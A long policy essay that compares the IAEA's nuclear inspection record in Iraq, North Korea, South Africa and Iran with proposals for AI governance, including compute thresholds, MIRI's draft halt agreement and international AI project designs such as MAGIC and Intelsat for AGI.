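Defenders of safeguards reply that inspectors have other checks besides accounting. A thief has to carry the plutonium out of the building, and a reprocessing plant has thick walls and few exits. Cameras, seals and radiation detectors can cover those exits, and inspectors can stay on site while the plant runs. These measures partly make up for the error in the accounts. But the chance of catching a thief on camera is harder to calculate than the error in a material balance, and an operator working for a cheating government might help to hide an unauthorised pipe or arrange a well-timed power cut. An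 international operator would have less reason to help a government cheat, but its accountants would face the same 80 kg error.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors came about twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared reactor fuel in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly trying several methods of enriching uranium, some in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections elsewhere in Iraq, but did not use it.

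The agency learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors everywhere. In June 1991 a team photographed trucks carrying away parts of calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had used calutrons at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient. The consultants had worried that inspectors would miss an unknown method, but in Iraq inspectors and intelligence agencies missed one that the consultants knew well.

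Iraq also planned to divert declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors found all the fuel still in place that November, and the bombing of January 1991 ended the work. If Iraq had removed the fuel, inspectors might have discovered this too late, because their visits were about six months apart.

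### North Korea from 1992

Inspection worked much better at first in North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, more than six years after the country joined the treaty. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990.

Inspectors tested North Korea's declaration by dating samples from the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate, and reprocessing removes the americium already present, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea had therefore made some plutonium it had not declared, although inspectors could not tell from the samples whether it was grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores.

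The IAEA demanded a special inspection of the two sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported the matter to the Security Council, where China opposed sanctions. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze held until the deal collapsed in late 2002, amid American accusations of secret enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, extracted plutonium from the fuel they had monitored, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return to North Korea among the agency's aims.

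### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa shows how much inspectors can find out when a government wants them to succeed. It had built six bombs from uranium it enriched itself, and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this only in March 1993. Inspectors had no right to examine the whole programme while South Africa was making the bombs, so they can't be said to have missed them.

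IAEA inspectors had to check that South Africa had not kept any of the uranium. They used old operating records to reconstruct what the enrichment plant had produced and compared the total with the declared stock. Some uranium-235 at first seemed to be missing, but further work on the records largely resolved the difference. The inspectors also interviewed staff, visited former weapons buildings and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. In 1993 the IAEA reported no sign that the inventory was incomplete. It could not be completely certain, because the plant had run for over a decade and its records contained measurement errors.

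### What the Additional Protocol changed

The failure in Iraq led governments to give inspectors more ways to look for undeclared nuclear activities. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards. Until then, routine inspections had mostly covered agreed points in declared plants. Under the protocol, a government must also report on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples at some other locations.

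Inspectors use this power sparingly, in 183 of their 3,011 field checks in 2018, according to World Nuclear News. The protocol doesn't let them go wherever they like in a country, and it gives them little access to bomb-design work that involves no nuclear material.

A government can refuse to sign an additional protocol. By the end of June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not. The IAEA needs the protocol to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, and can otherwise vouch only for the material the state has declared. It reported that it reached the broader conclusion in 2024 for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, it could vouch only for declared material because it was still checking for undeclared work.

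In *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the IAEA describes how it decides where to look. Its analysts map the routes by which a country could get material for a bomb, including through secret plants, and estimate how long each would take. Routes that would take two years or less, and those that use especially sensitive material, get the most attention. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states.

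### A small inspectorate with a flat budget

The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant. The IAEA has about 275 regular inspectors for the whole world, in a safeguards department of around 870. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, reports that the agency employs about 2,500 people in total. It manages with so few inspectors partly because it uses cameras and laboratories for some of the work, and partly because it doesn't try to follow scientists and students around, which the consultants thought inspectors would have to do.

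IAEA staff made nearly 3,000 field checks in 191 states in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). They also collected nearly 1,000 samples, verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and bought over 2,800 satellite images. In 2023 the agency recorded 14,302 days of fieldwork, an average of about 11 days for each of the roughly 1,300 places under safeguards.

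*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. The total is the same as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation, while the amount of material to inspect keeps growing. Governments also pay late. In 2026 the EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of the contributions due for 2025, was still unpaid.

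### Iran from 2002 to the present

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors reached Natanz in February 2003 and learned that Iran had been working on centrifuges since the mid-1980s. The rules Iran had accepted required it to submit the plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building the plant did not in itself break them. But Iran had broken other rules by secretly importing uranium and experimenting with it. The IAEA's board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and reported it to the Security Council the following year. In 2009 Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Fordow, after Western intelligence agencies had discovered it.

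Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran accepted stricter inspection, applied the Additional Protocol and limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits openly the next year. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and was soon enriching uranium to 60 per cent, while inspectors continued to measure the stock.

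In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA reported that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at three sites. It judged that the sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At that level, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA considers roughly enough for one bomb. By November 2026 inspectors had not seen the uranium for 17 months, although the IAEA aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month.

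By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities that the bombing had spared, according to the IAEA. All field inspections stopped again in February 2026, when a second round of strikes began, and resumed in June only at the Bushehr power station. That month the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that an interim accord between Iran and the United States required access for inspectors. Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, reported that an Iranian deputy foreign minister had denied any plan to grant it.

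In November, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites or to another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the 2025 strikes. They had been due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) quotes the IAEA as saying it "does not know" exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

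Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the disruption to inspections. Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster. Iran also fears that inspectors' information could leak to governments that might bomb it again. The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no technical obstacle prevents a visit, Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's complaint has some force, since until the attacks the inspectors knew how much highly enriched uranium there was. But its safeguards agreement still requires it to account for the material, and a government with something to hide could give the same reasons for refusing inspections.

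### What ownership would have cured

Inspection can fail because inspectors miss a violation, detect it late, or detect it but governments do not respond effectively. Iraq before 1991 is the clearest case of a missed violation. International ownership of the reactors at Tuwaitha would not have revealed calutrons elsewhere. Resident international staff might have noticed odd activity in neighbouring buildings, and would have made it harder to remove the reactor fuel unseen. But the main remedy was a wider search, which governments later provided for through the Additional Protocol without transferring ownership.

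Inspectors did not know about Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz until others exposed it, and international ownership of the declared plants would not have changed that. Governments then added to the delay by arguing for years about what the programme was for. A clear ban on national enrichment, with or without an international owner, could have made that argument much shorter.

North Korea's plutonium is the clearest example of detection without an effective response. A government that expels inspectors can expel international managers too. Seizing the managers' plant might alarm other governments more than expelling inspectors would, but they would still have to agree on what to do, and a powerful friend can protect the violator. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties and found a similar reluctance at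 an earlier stage, with governments tending not to demand inspections of a suspected violator that had a great power's support.

International operation could have made the most difference in the case of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran produced it in declared plants while inspectors measured it. This was the legal build-up that the consultants had feared, although the Security Council had at one time ordered Iran to stop enriching. An international operator supplying fuel for power stations would have had no reason to enrich uranium that far, since the fuel at Bushehr is enriched to only 4.5 per cent. Changing the legal owner would have achieved little if Iran had continued to run the centrifuges. Inspection combined with a limit on enrichment also prevented the build-up under the 2015 agreement, but only while the governments kept to it.

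## Is there a stage of AI development that could be reserved to an international body?

Large training runs are the best candidate. They need thousands of specialised chips, only a few companies carry them out, and a treaty can define them by the compute they use. Governments could reserve these runs to an international developer or ban them entirely. But a fixed compute limit would not stay useful for long, because developers need less compute every year to reach a given level of capability. It would also do little to control models that people already have.

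### From the chip factory to the released model

A bright-line rule works best when it covers a step that outsiders can see, that few honest people need to carry out themselves, and that accounts for most of the danger. The table applies these tests to AI.

| Stage | Does it leave visible traces? | Do honest actors need to do it themselves? | Is the danger confined to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making AI chips | Yes, in a few factories | Few make chips, but many buy them | No, most chips do harmless work |
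| Running large clusters | Yes | Yes, including cloud companies | No, the same cluster can do safe or dangerous work |
| Training a large new model | Yes, as long as it takes a large cluster | Only a few developers | Mostly, if existing models are safe |
| Further training of an existing model | Often not | Yes, to adapt models to particular jobs | No |
| AI research | Few | Yes, in companies and universities | No, it makes the other stages easier |
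| Running models | Only on a large scale | Yes, everyone who uses AI depends on it | No, but it grows as models improve |
| Copying released weights | Hardly any | Yes, to run or study open models | No |

AI chips are the nearest equivalent of uranium ore, and their manufacture is easier to monitor than mining was. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, add that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, though China is building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues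 work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

An international body could own the chip factories, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have owned uranium mines. It would then have many customers besides the frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. The body would still have to check what its customers did with their chips. Owning the factories would also give it no control over the millions of chips already sold.

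Large clusters are visible too. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. But finding a cluster does not reveal what its owner uses it for, and governments would have to take over most of the cloud computing industry to reserve every large cluster.

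Training is a much narrower activity. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each doing one or two a year. Their customers need access to the finished model, which someone else could train. The later stages would be impractical to reserve because too many people take part in them and a small operation leaves little trace. They still matter because each offers a way to gain dangerous capabilities without a large training run.

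### A limit on operations

A compute threshold is a rule that applies to any training run above a certain number of operations. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers can't be sure what a model can do until they have trained it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that finding out after training might be too late. Developers can estimate the number of operations in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the total.

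*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) was an early proposal to let only one project train models using more than 10^24 FLOP. Governments would require cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else. The threshold was already low, since GPT-4, released the same year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by Belfield's estimate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the largest frontier training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and that the compute used in the biggest runs was growing about fivefold a year. The largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 500 times the MAGIC threshold.

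Some supporters of a compute threshold would allow training runs above it, subject to oversight. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which these runs would face audits and strict oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls thresholds one of the best available ways to pick out models for further scrutiny. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about what role training compute should play.

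A threshold for scrutiny can be less accurate than one for prohibition, because a developer whose harmless model is audited loses some time and money, whereas a ban keeps the model from everyone. The two thresholds also need to move in opposite directions. Belfield described a 10^26 FLOP threshold for scrutiny that would rise over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. A ban on dangerous capabilities has to become stricter as training becomes more efficient, and Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that MAGIC would need to lower its compute limit.

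### A ban with no international developer

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 uses the same 10^24 FLOP limit as MAGIC, but does not create an international developer that could exceed it. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

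| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with less than 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only listed techniques and need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
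| Further training of a model older than the agreement with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train | Monitored or banned |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of the larger clusters |

The cap on new models is strict, at 10^24 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute. MIRI says nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and admits that the draft is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would be too little with the methods available when the agreement begins.

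Under the draft, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limit "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would not have to prove a motive, as under the monopoly proposed in 1946.

Private owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored centre and use them remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. A technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards, and factories whose chips it could not track would have to stop making them.

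Scher and colleagues prefer a halt over an international project because they think nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. They expect the halt might last decades. A globally monitored development project appears in the draft only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions.

The consultants of 1946 would have objected that a controller who develops nothing soon loses touch with the technology. The draft partly addresses this by letting the technical body test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would show how much capability a given amount of compute can produce. The body would still learn less than an international developer with its own frontier models, but it would also have fewer dangerous discoveries to leak. Hausenloy and colleagues warned that MAGIC might find ways to get the same capability from smaller models, and that others could then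 use those methods to make the largest models far more capable.

### How long 16 chips would take

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make a forbidden training run too slow to be worthwhile. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. If a developer achieves half that speed in practice, 16 of them perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

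A run of 10^24 FLOP would then take

10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years.

MIRI's own figure is 730 days, because MIRI assumes the chips use a less precise 8-bit format, which doubles their speed. The smaller runs that need approval, starting at 10^22 FLOP, would take one or two weeks.

These times get shorter as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table shows how long 16 chips using the 16-bit format would take to match the capability of a 10^24 FLOP model trained at the start of the agreement, at three possible rates of progress. Using the 8-bit format would halve each time.

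| Years of progress | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Twentyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 1 | 16 months | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 5 months | 6 weeks | 4 days |
| 3 | 8 weeks | 1 week | 4 hours |

Even at the threefold rate, the original margin is less than four years, because a violator could wait 16 months for better methods, train for 11, and finish in 27 months. After a little over four years of progress, the same capability would take less than 10^22 FLOP, so the developer would not have to report the run.

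The threefold rate may be too low. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of about sixfold. Ho and colleagues used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then separated the effect of better methods from that of more compute. For the second step they relied on only three families of Meta's Llama models, and their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

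In *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, later tracked the least compute that had been enough to reach each score on another index. He found that it fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how he averaged the results. His overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 200-fold. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual scores ranged from about twofold to many thousandfold.

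The highest rates may overstate the danger to the agreement. They measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached, often with help from the stronger model's output, and nobody could copy a superintelligence that did not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that better methods helped much less in small runs. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only twentyfold, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000-fold. This is reassuring about very small runs, but the draft's approval threshold is a million times higher.

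The coalition could respond by lowering the limit on unmonitored chips. To keep the same margin at the threefold rate, it would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and do not think governments should monitor them.

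This is why their draft also restricts research on better training methods, more efficient chips and ways to train outside monitored facilities, while allowing work on particular applications such as drug discovery. The coalition would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but that millions of people have at least basic knowledge of the field.

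The restriction on research is much harder to apply than the training limit, because an official would have to judge whether an idea would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. The same idea might also make a medical model cheaper to train. The 1946 consultants' warning against policing curiosity applies here. A small group might also make an important discovery without using many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. The training limit can therefore last only if governments also enforce the restriction on research, despite its vagueness.

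### Hidden clusters working together

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold remain safe. Better methods could undermine both conditions. Distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model over a network, could undermine the first even if the total compute required stays the same.

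A hundred hidden clusters of 16 chips each could in theory complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about two weeks, but a run as large as Grok 4's would take them about 20 years. In practice, slow connections between clusters would waste some of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on chips spread across continents, but that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. It warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

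The draft already prohibited such networks, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) found that inspectors might have trouble enforcing the rule, because an operator caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of a larger network. MIRI therefore added a limit on the memory in an unmonitored cluster, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run. Such a run would still be possible, but MIRI thinks it would need tens of thousands of sites and so many technicians that someone would probably report it. This argument is good for frontier-scale runs but weaker for runs just above 10^24 FLOP, which the draft also forbids and which need far fewer chips.

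### Capability without a new training run

Developers can also improve a model after its main training by training it further or letting it use more compute on each problem when it runs. Scher and colleagues cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, but by the same arithmetic 16 chips would reach that limit in under five months. The cap on unmonitored chips therefore protects much less against illegal further training than against training a large model from scratch.

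A limit on training also doesn't limit how many copies of a model people run. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute grew 2.6-fold. If existing models can do useful AI research, many copies could look for the more efficient methods the agreement is supposed to prevent. The draft would let inspectors monitor what large clusters are doing, but Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

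In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is now more than a year old, and models have improved considerably since. If it no longer holds, a ban on large training runs would leave much of the danger in place, and governments would also have to control how people use existing models.

Openly released weights make this harder, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips. The best open models are only months behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above their 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025, many with open weights, and accept that governments could not stop people from using the open ones. An agreement could prevent companies from training and releasing stronger models, but every release before it took effect would add to the capability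 it could not control.

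## What would an internationally owned AI project look like?

Governments that reserved the largest training runs for an international developer would still have to decide who owned it, who operated it, who voted, and whether anyone else could do the same work. Most published designs aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any economically useful task at least as well as a person. Two of the main designs would create an exclusive project, as the 1946 plan proposed for atomic energy, but only one of them would have the international body develop the technology itself.

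### MAGIC, a single laboratory

MAGIC, the early proposal to let only one project train the largest models, comes closest to the Atomic Development Authority. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted that project to be a single, highly secure laboratory supported by its member states. Developers of narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue their work as before.

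MAGIC's scientists would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and look for designs they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded, and would otherwise wait for a breakthrough. Their first products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for medicine, and all the members would share the results. The laboratory's computers would not be connected to the internet. Its staff would work in separate groups, face prison for leaking secrets and agree not to take similar jobs after leaving.

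Every country could join the ban and share the benefits, but far fewer would take part in the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many competing groups. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would be harder to secure than a single centre.

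They do not say how the members would vote, and they deliberately leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the plan. The missing voting rule is a serious gap because somebody would have to decide when a model was safe enough to build on, and a member that expected to profit from the next model might judge the evidence differently from one that feared it.

A later plan, *A Narrow Path*, puts the ban first. Countries would immediately adopt laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions, including a joint laboratory, would follow in a second phase to make the controls last. This way, the ban could begin before governments agreed on how to run a laboratory, and it would survive if the laboratory failed.

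### Intelsat for AGI

The other exclusive design is named after Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Members invested money, paid to use the satellites and received a return. Each member's share of the vote depended on how much it was expected to use the system. The United States started with 60.1 per cent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, but 14 kinds of important decision required another 12.5 per cent, so it needed some European support for those.

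A private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat and hired other companies to develop the satellites. The first satellite was launched in 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent by 1969. The founders had agreed to renegotiate their terms, and new terms in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat. Governments privatised the organisation in 2001.

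In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill adapted this model for AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. The project would own the models but hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. MacAskill regards the plan as a best guess and expects many of its details to be wrong.

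The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that neither train frontier models without permission nor attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity, except for companies, which would have no votes.

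A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. They would include

- which company to hire,
- what limits to put on the values and loyalties of the AI, and
- when to deploy a model or release its weights.

The two-thirds voting requirement for major decisions is a weaker check on the United States than it seems. If nobody had yet bought any of the last 23 per cent of equity, or if only companies had, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting units, or 67.5 per cent, just enough to meet the requirement alone. Its share would be larger still if countries outside the project could not vote with their 10 per cent. The allies' main protection would be the rule that six founders must agree, but the draft treaty attached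 to the Forethought plan leaves it out.

The draft treaty also softens the ban on outside training. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP if the project approved the run and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This threshold is 1,000 times MAGIC's and about twice the compute used for Grok 4, and the project could change it as methods improved. An unapproved outside run above the threshold would be a violation, much as an unlicensed private mine would have been under Baruch's scheme.

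MacAskill also borrows Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. A permanent treaty would replace the first one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. This promise may be worth less to the allies than it was in the 1960s. The United States then needed other countries to build ground stations, or to let American companies build them, and it still needed their cooperation when the new talks began. Once it had AGI, it might need its allies much less.

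### Joint projects that leave rivals free to compete

Other designs would create a new developer without forbidding anyone else's work. One comes from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), by 29 researchers and policy specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It addresses "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The paper estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Bridge powers must therefore depend on American or Chinese models, or use less AI and fall behind.

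The proposed partnership would pool its members' money, chips, data and researchers in a few core facilities, and would probably license the resulting models to members. Appointed managers would run it under the members' supervision, and the founders would choose the voting rules. Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership could recruit the talent it needs because 87 of the 100 most cited machine learning researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count is generous, since it includes people who left for American companies long ago and may not want to return.

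A similar plan for Europe borrows the name of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded to share the cost of particle accelerators. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes an institution founded by countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Its own staff would do the most sensitive research, while programme directors would fund outside teams for much of the rest. It would specialise in AI that people can trust, and would normally license its models to companies instead of selling them to the public.

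A board of political representatives would control this European institution. Votes would be weighted partly by each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists because they expected governments to seek influence anyway and preferred that they do it openly. Two panels of independent experts would advise the board, one on whether the institution was keeping to its mission and the other on whether a model was fit for wider use.

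Belfield proposed a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and received different levels of access while the United States stayed in charge. Allies in the AI partnership would probably have no formal vote. The US government would consult them and then decide, though it would have to keep most of them reasonably content because they could withdraw their money and resources.

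Belfield's partnership would start with a pilot project and grow only if the pilot went well. It might eventually become nearly exclusive, through chip sales rather than a ban. Chipmakers would sell their newest products first, or even only, to the partnership, which would resell them once it had moved to the next generation. Private developers could join the partnership or use older chips. This would slow rivals that depend on Western suppliers, but a country that made its own chips wouldn't break any rule by training a frontier model.

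### Shares in a company

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving development to one or more AI companies, probably American, in which people, pension funds and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) says he does not hold the proposal with a very high level of conviction, but wants it available for comparison.

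Under Bostrom's proposal, no international body would hold title to anything, so it is not international ownership in the sense used for the Atomic Development Authority. It would spread profits much more widely than control. In his illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, while special shares, which might go to founders and other key parties, carry 1,000 votes each. The host government could also forbid a product or halt development regardless of what the shareholders wanted.

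Bostrom compares the fairness of open investment with that of a project nationalised by the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have one of 0.96. Open investment is slightly fairer by this measure, but people who can't afford shares would still have to rely on a government or charity to buy them some.

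AI companies might find the open global investment model easier to accept. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* rates their likely openness to it as medium if it involves a single company and medium to high if it involves several, but rates their likely openness to projects modelled on CERN or Intelsat as low.

### How much of the 1946 plan survives

| Design | Who owns it | Who operates it | Is it exclusive? | Who votes |
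|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states together, on terms not specified | Its own scientists | Yes, above 10^24 FLOP | Not specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries and investors, through a body that owns the models | Companies under contract | Yes, above 10^27 FLOP, unless it approves a run | Countries, by equity |
| Bridge-power partnership | Member countries together | Appointed managers, at a few core facilities | No | For the founders to decide |
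| CERN for AI | A public European institution | Its own staff and outside teams it funds | No | Member countries, partly by investment |
| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Companies, with government security | Not at first; later perhaps through chip sales | The United States decides after consulting others |
| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | The companies | Not by itself | Shareholders, by type of share |

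The consultants of 1946 hoped that a monopoly would make violations obvious and end lawful rivalry. A joint project would do neither if others could still do the same work. If the bridge powers trained a frontier model, American and Chinese companies could lawfully train a larger one the next day. The partnership would add another competitor at the frontier, though it might be good for its members' independence, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that its example would encourage more responsible development elsewhere.

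MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI would both combine a jointly owned project with a ban on training outside it. The ban would prevent rival projects, at least among members, and the project would give members a reason to accept the ban by offering them a share of what it produces. Bostrom similarly argues that a joint laboratory modelled on CERN or Intelsat would not stop rival projects unless governments also agreed to close them.

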